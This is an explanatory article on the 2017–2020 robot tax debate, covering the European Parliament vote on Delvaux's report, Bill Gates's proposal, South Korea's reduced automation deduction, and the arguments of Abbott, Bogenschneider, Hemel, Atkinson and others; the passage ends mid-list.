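# Orly Mazur and the robot tax debate of 2017 to 2020

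## The 2017 calls for a robot tax: Bill Gates and the European Parliament

Orly Mazur is a professor of tax law at Southern Methodist University. In "Taxing the Robots", a 2019 article in the Pepperdine Law Review, she asked whether governments should put a special tax on firms that replace workers with machines. She argued that they should not, and that they should instead tax income from capital and income from work alike.

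When Mazur's article appeared, people had been arguing over the "robot tax" for about two years. The term covers any tax, or loss of a tax break, that falls on a firm because it uses machines in place of workers. Two events in February 2017 made the idea widely known. On the 16th, the European Parliament struck a passage about such a tax from a resolution on robotics, and on the 17th, the news site Quartz published an interview in which Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, spoke in favour of one. Both events arose from the worry that governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages, which machines don't earn.

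### Taxes on a wage and on a machine

Labour income is what people earn by working, chiefly wages and salaries. The US federal government taxes it mainly through income tax, at rates that rise with the worker's income, and payroll tax, a tax on wages that funds social insurance. The payroll tax is 12.4% for Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme, up to a yearly ceiling ($127,200 of wages in 2017), and 2.9% for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, with no ceiling. Employer and employee each pay half, but many economists think that workers bear much of the employer's half through lower pay. The term "tax incidence" refers to who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who formally pays it.

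Gates would use the example of a factory worker earning $50,000 a year. At 2017 rates, the payroll tax on that wage was $7,650. A single worker with no children who took the standard deduction also owed roughly $5,600 in income tax, so the federal government collected about $13,300 a year from the job. The employer deducted the wage and its half of the payroll tax from its taxable profit as business expenses.

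Nobody pays payroll tax on a machine, because it earns no wage. Its owner also deducts its cost from taxable profit, normally in instalments over the years it takes to wear out. If a machine costs $250,000 and lasts five years, the firm deducts $50,000 a year in equal instalments. At 35%, the top federal corporate rate in 2017, each instalment saves it $17,500 in tax. Accelerated depreciation lets the firm deduct the cost faster than the machine loses value. Expensing, the extreme case, lets it deduct all $250,000 in the year of purchase and save $87,500 at once. The total deduction is the same, but the firm gets the tax savings earlier and can use the money in the meantime. In early 2017 US law let firms deduct half the cost of most new equipment in the first year, plus the ordinary instalments on the rest. The tax act that Congress passed that December raised that share to 100%.

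The machine's earnings are still taxed. If it makes the firm more profitable, the firm owes corporate tax on the extra profit, and its shareholders owe tax on their dividends and on any gain when they sell their shares. These are forms of capital income, which is what owners earn from assets. But replacing a worker with a machine changes the tax base, meaning the total income, spending or property on which a government charges a tax. Some of it moves from wages to profits, and payroll tax applies only to wages. If the tax rules also lead a firm to choose a machine when it would otherwise have kept the worker, they violate tax neutrality, the principle that taxes should not change which of two options a firm chooses. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider later based their case for taxing automation on this principle.

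### What Delvaux's reports asked for

European welfare states also rely heavily on contributions from wages, and the idea of a robot tax first entered an official text in Europe. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament from the centre-left S&D group, was drafting a report on robots for the Legal Affairs Committee. Only a few lines of it dealt with tax, and most of the rest covered other subjects, above all who should pay when a robot injures someone.

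Delvaux (2016), in *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, warned that robots might take over much of the work people do and so endanger social security systems "if the current basis of taxation is maintained". She raised the "possible need" to make companies report how much robotics and AI contributed to their economic results, "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions". In the same paragraph, she invited member states to seriously consider a general basic income.

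The proposed reporting duty could have prepared the way for a tax, since a government would need to know the robots' share of a firm's results before taxing it. The paragraph only suggested considering this duty, but Delvaux's annex on what the EU legislation should contain was firmer. There she wanted companies to be obliged to disclose their use of robots, what they saved in social security contributions as a result, and the share of their revenue that came from robotics and AI. Neither passage contained a levy, but some press coverage went further than the draft. A Reuters story of June 2016, published by Fortune as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), reported that owners could become liable for social security payments on their robots if the EU adopted the plan. In Project Syndicate's *Robotization Without Taxation?* (March 2017), the economist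 Robert Shiller also traced the idea of a robot tax to the draft, though the passage he quoted from it was about reporting.

By January 2017 the committee had a revised text without the reporting clause. Delvaux (2017), in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, instead mentioned a tax explicitly. Recital K said that the likelihood of "levying tax on the work performed by a robot", or of charging a fee for using and maintaining one, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for workers whose jobs had been reduced or eliminated. Paragraph 44 called for a debate on whether Europe's tax and social systems could last, with basic income among the options.

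The second text went further than the first by naming a tax, but it too only raised the possibility. It did so in a recital, one of the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for a resolution, while the requests come in the numbered paragraphs. The Parliament also had no power to create a robot tax. The resolution was a request to the European Commission, which could decline if it gave reasons, and EU tax laws generally need the unanimous agreement of the member governments.

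### The vote of 16 February 2017

The members debated the report the day before they voted. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), Delvaux said that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. She asked for a reasoned debate on basic income and alternative ways of funding it, but did not argue for a robot tax by name. Michał Boni, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), answered that "this is not the time for new taxes" and preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian member of the liberal ALDE group, warned that a tax on robots would "kill innovation", an objection the robotics industry shared.

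ALDE and the EPP both asked for a separate vote on recital K and a two-part vote on paragraph 44. The vote counts below come from the European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017).

| Passage | For | Against | Abstentions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital K: examine a tax or fee on robots | 288 | 302 | 22 | Rejected |
| Recital L: robotics may concentrate wealth in few hands | 309 | 301 | 9 | Kept |
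| Paragraph 44, first half: study the effects on social security | 582 | 34 | 4 | Kept |
| Paragraph 44, second half: debate tax systems and basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Rejected |
| Whole resolution | 396 | 123 | 85 | Adopted |

The robot tax recital lost by 14 votes, so eight members changing sides would have saved it. The resolution as a whole passed by a much more comfortable majority. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), omits the recital, and paragraph 44 is limited to a request that the Commission analyse how robots might affect the finances of social security. The text keeps the warning about concentrated wealth but does not suggest a tax alongside it.

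The final vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, probably because someone copied the wrong line of the minutes. Those numbers appear two lines above the final count, for a vote on whether a recital about liability should keep the word "strictly".

Delvaux was pleased that the report had passed but unhappy about what it had lost. In a statement in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, she said a "right-wing coalition of ALDE, EPP and ECR" (ECR is the European Conservatives and Reformists) had refused to consider that robots might harm the job market and had "rejected an open-minded and forward-looking debate". This account of the vote is hers, though the requests for separate votes are consistent with it for ALDE and the EPP.

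Her complaint that her opponents had refused a debate describes the vote more accurately than some of the news reports did. Georgina Prodhan reported for Reuters, in *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars*, that the Parliament had rejected a proposal to impose a robot tax on owners. The members had declined to call for a study of such a tax, and no proposal to impose one was before them.

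### Gates's interview

The next day, Quartz published an interview, *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, which gave the idea a far better-known advocate who had made his fortune in software. Kevin Delaney opened by asking about a tax on the installation of factory robots to pay for retraining, according to the full transcript in *Bill Gates*, a version that the World Economic Forum republished. Gates replied that a human worker who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays income tax and social security tax on that income. If a robot comes in to do the same job, he argued, one would expect the government to "tax the robot at a similar level".

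Gates argued that automation would free workers for jobs that still need human empathy and are short of staff, such as looking after the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. In his view, society would be better off if displaced factory workers could retrain for this work. Because these jobs need funding, he reasoned, the government could not simply give up the tax it used to collect on factory wages. He did not think business could manage the shift by itself, because much of the freed labour would have to go to helping people on lower incomes. He also liked that a tax lets the government raise the money first and then decide how to use it.

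Delaney asked whether such a tax could avoid discouraging innovation. Gates replied that when people see the arrival of robots as a net loss, a government ought to be willing to raise the tax and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat". He wanted this option because he expected machines to become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at about the same time, within 20 years. He said a slower pace would let governments find out which communities suffer most and which transition programmes work. He added that it would be very bad if people felt more fear than enthusiasm about innovation, and that taxing automation was better than banning parts of it.

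Gates suggested a tax at "a similar level" but did not give a rate or say what the government should measure. If he meant the whole federal tax on a $50,000 wage, the figure would be around $13,300 a year for each job. The government could tax the price of the machine, the profit it adds or the wage it replaces. Taxing the replaced wage is closest to his example and probably the hardest to run, because one machine may do half of one person's job or the jobs of 20 people, and a warehouse that has used robots since it opened has not replaced any workers.

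Gates also did not define a robot. He touched on the problem when he mentioned self-ordering at restaurants and asked, "what do you call that?", but he moved on to a machine that makes hamburgers without answering. His two aims, slowing automation and raising revenue, partly conflict, since the tax collects nothing when it keeps a firm from buying a robot. A modest rate might bring some delay and some revenue, and his word "somewhat" suggests he had this in mind. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, attacked the proposal within weeks.

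### South Korea's smaller tax break

South Korea came closest to legislation that year. In August 2017 its government announced a plan to reduce a tax deduction for firms that invest in automation equipment. Firms could then deduct between 3% and 7% of their spending on such equipment from their corporate tax bill, with higher rates for smaller firms. The plan would cut the rates by up to two percentage points. With the full cut, a firm on the 3% rate that spent 10 billion won would save 100 million won instead of 300 million.

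Newspapers soon called this the world's first robot tax. The loss of a tax break can be a robot tax in the broad sense, but the label fits the Korean plan only loosely. South Korea reduced a deduction for buying automation equipment and put no new charge on robots. The reduction applied whether or not the equipment cost any worker a job. The same plan also extended the deduction, which had been due to expire at the end of 2017, for two more years at the lower rates, so a firm that bought automation equipment in 2018 would still pay less tax for having done so.

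## Abbott and Bogenschneider's case that the tax system favours machines

South Korea's plan dealt with a single tax break. Five months earlier, in March, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2017) had argued in a working paper that the US tax system as a whole gives firms a reason to automate. Both taught law at the University of Surrey in England. The Harvard Law & Policy Review published the final version, *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018).

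Abbott and Bogenschneider claimed that taxes lead firms to automate work that a person would do more cheaply if there were no taxes, and that automation reduces public revenue. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a firm may replace a worker for reasons unrelated to tax and still leave the government with less money.

### The $50,000 robot

In their example, a robot costs $50,000 to buy, maintain and run over some period. A worker who produces the same output costs $45,000 in wages, healthcare and retirement contributions. Without taxes, the firm would keep the worker. But if tax benefits available only for the robot cut its cost to $40,000, the firm saves $5,000 by automating. The robot still uses $5,000 more in resources than the worker, and the government gives up $10,000 in revenue.

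Abbott and Bogenschneider attributed these benefits to three features of the tax system. Firms pay no payroll tax on machines, and they can use accelerated depreciation, which has no equivalent for wages. US states also often exempt business machinery from sales tax, while workers pay it on what they buy and may need higher wages to compensate. They also mentioned an accounting motive, since a firm that deducts a machine faster for tax purposes than in its published accounts can report higher earnings to investors.

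Abbott and Bogenschneider chose the $10,000 as an illustration and did not derive it from actual tax rules. It is large compared with payroll tax. Even if the worker's whole $45,000 were wages, the employer's half of that tax would be about $3,440, and both halves together about $6,890. The rest would have to come from early deductions and sales tax exemptions, because the firm can take the ordinary business deduction for wages too. The example shows how taxes could reverse a firm's choice, but not how often they do.

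### The estimate of lost revenue

For the second claim, Abbott and Bogenschneider multiplied the wages at risk by the tax that workers pay on them. The McKinsey Global Institute had estimated in January 2017 that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities, and that Americans earn $2.7 trillion a year from the activities at risk. Abbott and Bogenschneider put workers' effective tax rate, counting every kind of tax, at between 25% and 55%. This gives a tax loss of between $675 billion and about $1.5 trillion a year, which they called a very rough estimate.

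The figure is better read as an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that firms automate everything they technically can and that the displaced workers never again earn a taxable wage. Abbott and Bogenschneider do not state the second assumption, which is hard to reconcile with their own remark that technology created more jobs than it destroyed in every earlier automation scare.

The estimate also leaves out the tax on the extra profit. If the whole $2.7 trillion became corporate profit, the 21% rate that took effect in 2018 would bring in $567 billion, most of the lower estimate. The actual revenue would be smaller, since firms would have to pay for the machines and would probably pass some of the savings on to customers. Large corporations also pay less than the official rate. Abbott and Bogenschneider say that many technology companies paid under 10%, and at 10% the same profit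 would bring in $270 billion.

### Five proposals

Abbott and Bogenschneider suggested five measures, which governments could combine. One was to take away part of the depreciation deduction from firms above a set level of automation, much as Americans with incomes over $80,000 lose the deduction for student loan interest. South Korea's plan was a mild version of this. The US Treasury would have to work out how to measure a firm's level of automation. Abbott and Bogenschneider conceded that the change would discourage investment, that multinational firms might invest in other countries instead, and that it would not make up for the shrinking payroll tax base that funds social insurance.

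An "automation tax" on layoffs would target the replacement of workers more directly. Many US states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if they lay off more people. The federal government could use the same records to charge firms for layoffs that the Treasury attributed to automation. Abbott and Bogenschneider conceded that this would raise corporate taxes, complicate the tax system and encourage firms to rush layoffs through before the law took effect. To prevent that rush, they wanted the government to count layoffs from an earlier date.

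In *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020), the law professor Daniel Hemel pointed out another problem with the tax. A bar that replaced a bartender with a robot would owe it, but a new bar that opened with robots would not, because it had never laid anyone off. The tax could therefore hasten the decline of businesses that still employ people.

Abbott and Bogenschneider also suggested making workers cheaper to employ by abolishing the employer's half of the payroll tax and letting firms deduct future wages early, as they do with the cost of machines. This would remove the tax advantage of machines without a robot tax, but it would be very expensive. Payroll and self-employment contributions made up about 35% of net federal tax collections, and Abbott and Bogenschneider accepted that losing the employers' share would speed up the insolvency of Social Security unless other revenue replaced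 it.

Their fourth idea was a "corporate self-employment tax". Self-employed Americans pay a substitute for payroll tax on their own earnings, and a company with high profits and few employees would likewise pay roughly the tax that human workers would have generated. The Treasury would compare each firm's profits with its total pay and charge those above a threshold for their industry. William Meisel, whose 2013 book they cite, had proposed a similar tax based on sales per employee, because firms can manipulate their profits. Abbott and Bogenschneider preferred profits because a tax on sales would fall heavily on discount shops with thin margins. They named no drawback of their own version, but a high ratio of profit to pay is poor evidence of automation, since a company may also have a high ratio because it owns a valuable patent.

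Abbott and Bogenschneider's last option was a higher corporate tax rate, so that capital would carry more of the tax burden. They listed more drawbacks for this than for any other option. A higher rate would make every early deduction worth more, which would strengthen the incentive to automate unless the government also changed the deductions. It would also raise taxes on firms that had not automated, and firms might pass the cost on to workers or customers. It might deter investors, and corporations would oppose it.

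In a June 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers*, Abbott and Bogenschneider acknowledged that treating workers and machines equally would not bring back the lost revenue. Some firms would still automate because the machine really was cheaper. The two thought governments might have to rethink altogether how they tax labour and capital to recover that revenue.

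### Hemel's reply

Hemel, whom Abbott and Bogenschneider had thanked for comments on their article, rejected both claims. He was also responding to Mazur, who accepts that the tax system encourages automation.

Hemel's most direct objection concerns Abbott and Bogenschneider's example of accelerated depreciation, which compares a robot that costs $100,000 today with a worker who earns $100,000 over seven years. They argued that the robot has the advantage because the firm might deduct $50,000 of the robot's cost in the first year but deducts the wages in seven equal parts. Hemel replied that the two options do not cost the same. At 10% interest, the firm could cover the worker's seven annual payments of $14,285.71 by setting aside $69,548.82 today, so a fair comparison would use a robot at that price.

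If the law allows expensing, a firm that buys the robot deducts $69,548.82 at once. A firm that hires the worker instead puts the same sum into another business investment and deducts that at once too. Each year it withdraws $14,285.71, which is taxable, and pays the wage, which is deductible, so the two cancel out. Either way, the firm deducts $69,548.82 at the start and pays tax on what the robot or the worker earns for it, so it will choose whichever is cheaper before tax.

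The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on where the firm keeps the money. A firm cannot deduct a bank deposit, and it owes tax on the interest. At a 21% tax rate, a 10% return leaves 7.9%. The firm would then do equally well by hiring the worker or by buying a robot for about $74,600, which is some $5,000 more than the worker would cost. Abbott and Bogenschneider had something like this in mind, since a footnote in their article describes a firm whose cash is earning a low return. But the robot's advantage shrinks as the return falls, to about $1,500 at 2% interest.

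Abbott and Bogenschneider's argument that payroll tax encourages automation works only if employers bear at least part of the tax. Hemel cited the standard view among economists that employees bear all of it through lower pay. If so, a worker costs the employer no more than if the tax did not exist, and the tax gives the employer no reason to automate. Employers plausibly bear some of the tax for workers on the minimum wage, whose pay cannot legally fall to absorb it. Hemel allowed that the standard view might be wrong, but thought that anyone who relied on the payroll tax argument had to show why.

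He also objected to the phrase "favours capital", because its meaning depends on what one considers equal treatment. In his example, Bart and Lisa each earn $10. Bart spends his money straight away, and after a 40% tax he has $6 to spend. Lisa saves hers for a period at 10%. What she can spend afterwards depends on the tax system:

| Tax system | Lisa can spend |
|---|---|
| Income tax: 40% on wages and on the return from saving | $6.36 |
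| Mixed system: 40% on wages, 20% on the return from saving | $6.48 |
| Consumption tax: 40% on spending only | $6.60 |

The US system is closest to the mixed one. It treats savers more generously than a pure income tax would and more harshly than a consumption tax would, and economists have long disagreed about which tax is better. This is a strong objection to the simple claim that the United States undertaxes capital. It is a weaker objection to the example of the $50,000 robot, because the comparison there is with a world without taxes, as Hemel recognised.

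Hemel argued that robots could even raise tax revenue, because much of a robot's price pays for the engineers who design it. A bar that installs robot bartenders in effect moves income from bartenders to engineers, who usually face higher tax rates. This works only if the money reaches people on salaries, and Hemel admitted that company founders, who take most of their gains in shares, can avoid much of the tax.

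### Measured tax rates and current law

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated how heavily the United States taxes labour and equipment. For labour, they combined payroll tax with the average income tax of people outside the top 5% of earners, and adjusted for benefits such as health insurance. This gave a rate of 25.5%, or up to 33.5% counting the public benefits people lose when they work. For equipment and software, they compared what an asset must earn before tax with what its investors keep. The resulting tax rate was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax act. More generous depreciation explains about half of the fall before that act.

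The effective tax rate can fall below zero when a firm borrows to buy a machine. Under expensing, the firm deducts both the full price of the machine and the interest on the loan. If the firm saves 21% in tax on the interest while its lenders pay about 17% tax on that interest, the effective rate is roughly minus 4%, which is a subsidy. Hemel's argument covers this kind of loan only if the lenders pay tax on the interest, but he noted that foreign and tax-exempt investors hold much of US corporate debt.

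These estimates support Abbott and Bogenschneider's view that labour bears the heavier tax. A supporter of consumption taxes could reply that a good tax system should produce such a gap. Acemoglu and colleagues instead asked which rates would leave people best off, given how much work and saving each tax discourages, and arrived at about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. They calculated that moving to these rates would raise employment by about 4%. They saw no need for a separate automation tax if the government adopted these rates, but thought one would help if it could not.

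The ideal rates are much less certain than the measured gap because they depend on the assumption that people's saving responds only weakly to tax. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick pointed to an earlier study in which the supply of capital was roughly ten or more times as responsive, which would make the ideal tax on capital lower.

Zwick also doubted that expensing matters much for automation, because it changes only the timing of deductions, which is worth little when interest rates are low. He cited studies finding that when earlier US rules allowed large first-year deductions, firms bought more equipment and local employment held steady or rose. One study found that these firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, so the overall employment figures may hide losses among the people whom machines replace most easily.

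The law has changed since both articles appeared. The 2017 act allowed full expensing only until the end of 2022, and the share of the cost that firms could deduct in the first year then fell in steps to 40% at the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, restored it to 100% for most equipment that firms acquire after 19 January 2025, with no end date. It also let firms expense some new factory buildings. Because the act left the corporate rate at 21%, the effective tax on equipment is probably close to 5% again. Hemel's assumption that a firm can expense its robot therefore fits current law, but a firm still gets no such deduction for money it keeps in the bank to pay wages.

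### Automation and tax revenue in Europe

In *Automation and Taxation* (2021), the closest test of the revenue claim, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis compared industrial robots per hour worked with tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. Until 2007, revenue tended to fall as robots spread, but the link was weak, with an estimate less than twice its standard error. From 2008 on, they found no significant link. They suggest that new jobs may eventually make up for those automation removes, and they consider it short-sighted to judge the effect on public budgets from the early years alone.

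The early fall came mainly from taxes on capital, whereas Abbott and Bogenschneider's argument implies a loss of taxes on wages. This mismatch may partly reflect how Hötte and colleagues sorted the taxes. In their data, capital taxes raise 13.3% of GDP and labour taxes 11.8%. Taxes on profits and property usually raise closer to 5% of GDP in these countries, so the capital category probably includes some income tax on wages.

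The later result is also less reassuring than it looks, because it rests on fewer observations and the 2008 financial crisis disrupted both production and tax policy, which could hide an effect of robots. The data end in 2016 and mostly cover a gradual spread of factory robots and office computers. Abbott and Bogenschneider's $2.7 trillion figure is based on the assumption that machines take over half of all work activities, and no country in the study came close to that.

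## Critics who said a robot tax would slow innovation, and the replies

Gates's critics worried more about growth than about public revenue. They argued that machines make a country richer, so a tax that leads firms to buy fewer machines leaves less income to share, even with the workers it is meant to protect.

Lawrence Summers called the tax "protectionism against progress", according to Merler's *Taxing Robots?*, a review of economists' reactions for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. He asked why Gates had singled out robots when many other innovations let firms produce more with less labour. He said that much innovation gives customers better products, and that innovators keep only a small part of the benefit because competitors copy them. He therefore saw as much reason to subsidise robots as to tax them. He argued that a high enough tax would stop companies from making robots, and he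 preferred to have the extra output and protect displaced workers through other taxes and transfers.

This last point is hard to dispute in principle. If a robot adds $100 to other people's incomes and costs a worker $60, the government can transfer $60 from the winners to the worker and still leave the winners $40 better off. But unless the government makes that transfer, the worker remains $60 worse off.

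The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, welcomed the European Parliament's vote. It said a robot tax "would have had a very negative impact on competitiveness and employment", as Prodhan reported, and pointed to the German car industry, which has both many robots and many workers. This is weak evidence, because growing sales may lead a carmaker both to buy robots and to hire people.

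### Atkinson's three rebuttals

Robert Atkinson, president of the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made a longer case in ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019). US output per hour had grown by only 1.2% a year since 2008, half the rate of the previous 13 years. He argued that robots could help raise that rate. He cited an estimate by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, roughly what steam power had added in Britain between 1850 and 1910.

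Atkinson then answered three arguments for the tax. One was that governments would otherwise lose revenue. He replied that automation does not reduce total employment, because a firm that cuts its costs lowers prices, raises wages or earns more profit, and people spend or invest that money, which creates other jobs. Firms that automate also often gain market share and so pay more corporate and payroll tax.

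Studies differ on whether industrial robots reduce employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that in the United States from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4% (Dizikes, 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). Atkinson cited a German study that found no effect on total employment in local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. He discounted a study of 116 European regions that found the labour force grew more slowly where robots spread faster. He objected that such studies look only at the regions that adopt robots and miss gains elsewhere, although the German study also looked at local markets.

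Job growth at firms that automate is also hard to interpret, because a firm that uses robots to win customers from its competitors may hire people while those competitors lay off workers. These studies also cover industrial robots and use data that end by 2014. Software that writes code or drafts documents affects other occupations and can spread without new factory equipment, so the results may not hold for AI.

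Hötte and colleagues' findings on revenue partly support Atkinson. In an additional estimate, they used imports of robots and computer equipment to isolate the effect of automation. More robots were associated with lower labour taxes and higher capital taxes as a share of GDP, with no clear change in total taxes. Abbott and Bogenschneider had predicted this shift, but also an overall loss of revenue. More computer equipment, however, was associated with lower total revenue.

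The next argument was that robots would increase inequality by moving income from workers to owners. Atkinson replied that competition forces firms to pass on most of their savings. Labour's share of US net income was about 69% in 1949 and 70% in 2017. But it had reached about 73% in the early 1990s, so it fell as robots and computers spread. Atkinson attributed this fall largely to housing. Between 1997 and 2017, rental income's share of gross domestic income rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of profits and interest rose by 0.5.

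This is a good answer to the claim that robot owners took the workers' share, but a weaker answer to worries about inequality among workers. Atkinson cited a White House estimate that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour and 4% of those paying over $40. He expected the economy to create more middle- and higher-paid jobs in their place. His conclusion that there is "no evidence or logic" for rising inequality therefore depends on many of the least educated workers being able to move into those jobs.

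Atkinson rejected the argument that taxes should be neutral between workers and machines. He agreed that tax breaks lead firms to buy more equipment. One study he cited found that larger first-year deductions raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other investment, by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. He thought the extra investment was desirable because equipment has "spillovers", benefits to people other than the buyer. For example, workers who learn to use a new machine take that knowledge to their next employer.

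Atkinson concluded from several studies that firms receive only about half of the total return on new equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and brings $90,000 to its buyer and $90,000 to others. Without a subsidy, the firm will not buy it, although society would gain $80,000. If the benefits to others, or spillovers, are this large, a neutral tax system leads to too little investment, and a robot tax reduces it further. But some of the studies he described concern information technology and others equipment in general, and none measured the spillovers from machines that replace workers.

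Summers had once opposed a subsidy of this kind. In 1979 he and Alan Auerbach estimated that a 12% investment tax credit would increase the stock of equipment by 18%. They still advised Congress to abolish the credit because it drew money away from housing and other buildings. Atkinson criticised them for putting neutrality ahead of growth.

### Adoption, invention and relocation

The warning that a robot tax would "slow innovation" can mean that firms would adopt existing machines more slowly, that engineers would invent fewer new ones, or that companies would move production abroad. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

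A robot tax would most likely slow the adoption of robots, and Gates wanted some slowing. The studies of first-year deductions suggest that firms respond to taxes on equipment. Merler reported that the economics writer Noah Smith thought adoption was already too slow, since productivity was stagnating and business investment was falling in rich countries. Smith preferred to cut payroll taxes for low earners and share capital income more widely. In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*, Seamans added that some robots complement workers, so fewer robots would also mean less hiring and slower wage growth.

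The effect on invention is less certain. A tax shrinks the market for robots and so reduces the reward for designing them, but manufacturers sell worldwide, and one country's tax affects only some of their customers. Atkinson's figures on deductions measure equipment purchases, not new inventions.

Relocation matters most for goods that firms can ship, since a car plant can move work abroad much more easily than a hospital or a restaurant can. Atkinson argued that lower trade barriers and container shipping had made investment much more mobile since the late 1970s, and that other countries were competing for it. Singapore let firms deduct the full cost of robots in the first year. Taiwan's tax credit for automation cost its government NT$7.8 billion, but by his account the resulting growth brought in NT$13.3 billion. The economist Tyler Cowen warned that employers might respond to a robot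 tax by moving work abroad and shipping the products back, instead of hiring at home.

### What counts as a robot

Kovacev (2020), in *A Taxing Dilemma*, listed defining what is taxed among the main obstacles to a workable robot tax, together with working out the tax's incidence and limiting the harm to innovation. He found that legislatures' attempts to draft such laws illustrated these difficulties. Definition is hard because a law limited to physical machines would miss software that does an accountant's work, while one covering all labour-saving software would include spreadsheets.

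Merler reported that Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, predicted that manufacturers would avoid a tax on robots by building AI into other machinery. The government would then have to tax all capital goods. He also thought that basing the tax on the replaced worker's last salary would cause endless disputes, because that reference salary would be partly arbitrary. He instead proposed a scheme that would not require a definition of a robot, in which companies would place a fixed part of their new share issues in a public trust that paid the returns equally to all citizens.

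Smith made the related point that it is very hard to distinguish technology that replaces people from technology that helps them. The same warehouse robot might replace staff at one firm and allow another to expand and hire. Defining what to tax is easier when a government only reduces an existing tax break, as South Korea did, because the law already specifies which equipment qualifies.

### Shiller's temporary levy

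Robert Shiller accepted that a robot tax would distort firms' choices but did not think this ruled it out, since almost every tax discourages something. In *Taxing robots?* (2017), he cited Frank Ramsey's 1927 argument that a government can keep distortions small by taxing all activities at different rates. He saw no reason in this to presume that the rate on robots should be zero. Activities that harm other people may deserve a higher rate, as with alcohol. He argued that robots do harm when they leave many people unable to support a family by working, because the whole community suffers.

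Shiller proposed a moderate and perhaps temporary robot tax as part of a broader plan. The revenue could pay for wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a worse-paid job. He doubted that governments would compensate workers in the way Summers wanted. He wrote that basic income and steeper taxes on high incomes lacked broad support, and that increases in top tax rates usually come in wartime and do not last. He expected voters to accept a robot tax more readily, but acknowledged that the public reaction to Delvaux's idea had been "overwhelmingly negative".

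### Bogenschneider's answers

Bogenschneider (2020) replied to the critics in more detail in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?* His replies concern the existing tax system. The title refers to a speculative part of the article, in which he predicts that advanced AI would choose to pay high income taxes.

On productivity, he argued that critics wrongly assume a robot is always more efficient than a worker. When a firm chooses a robot only because of tax breaks, as in the example of the $50,000 robot, removing them makes the economy more productive. This is a sound defence of neutral taxes, but it does not justify an extra tax on robots.

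His answer on spillovers was less convincing. He argued that large foreign companies can crowd out local ones, citing Starbucks, which could shift its profits to low-tax countries while European cafés could not. He thought such harm probably exceeded the spillovers at least sometimes. But this argument concerns tax avoidance by multinationals, and it hardly affects Atkinson's claim that new machines benefit other firms.

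Bogenschneider answered the objection about complexity by arguing that owners already have to classify their machines. A dishwasher's tax treatment depends on whether it is in a restaurant or a home, which the owner reports and the tax authority can check. But such rules depend only on how the owner uses the machine, while some robot taxes would also require the authority to establish whose work the machine had replaced.

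Bogenschneider also answered Hemel's argument that a firm can keep its workers and still get the early deduction by investing elsewhere. He noted that this doesn't work for purely financial investments, and argued that a firm investing in machinery would do even better if it also replaced its workers with robots. But the firm would need more money for those robots, and Hemel's comparison applies to that money too.

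On capital flight, Bogenschneider argued that high taxes can attract investment because they make deductions more valuable. A profitable firm that deducts $1 million for robots saves $250,000 at a 25% tax rate and nothing in a tax haven. It may then shift much of the profit from them abroad by adjusting the prices that companies in its group charge each other, a practice known as transfer pricing. He noted that growth is concentrated in high-tax places such as California, London and Frankfurt rather than in Caribbean tax havens. But the high-tax places also have skilled workers and large markets, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of taxes.

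The argument also works only for taxes that leave the deductions in place. Bogenschneider's own ratings of 11 proposals, which he called preliminary, reflect this. He rated a higher corporate tax rate "excellent" for incentives to invest, the loss of deductions "poor" and a fee on robots "terrible". None of the 11 combined excellent incentives with high revenue.

### How large a tax economic models support

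Shiller's use of Ramsey conflicts with a later result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed in 1971 that a government should not tax the machines firms use if it can tax every good and every kind of labour separately, because it can then redistribute income without distorting production. Real governments cannot tax each kind of labour separately, because people with the same income pay the same income tax whatever their skills. Costinot and Werning calculated how large a robot tax this limitation justifies in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022).

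In their model, robots widen the gap between low and high wages. The government can narrow it through income tax, but that discourages work. A robot tax reduces the gap in wages before income tax, at the cost of some output. To find the best rate, Costinot and Werning multiplied four quantities at each level of income and added up the results:

- the income tax rate on an extra dollar of earnings
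- the ratio of earnings to total spending on robots
- a measure of how strongly people's work responds to pay
- the change in relative wages when the number of robots rises

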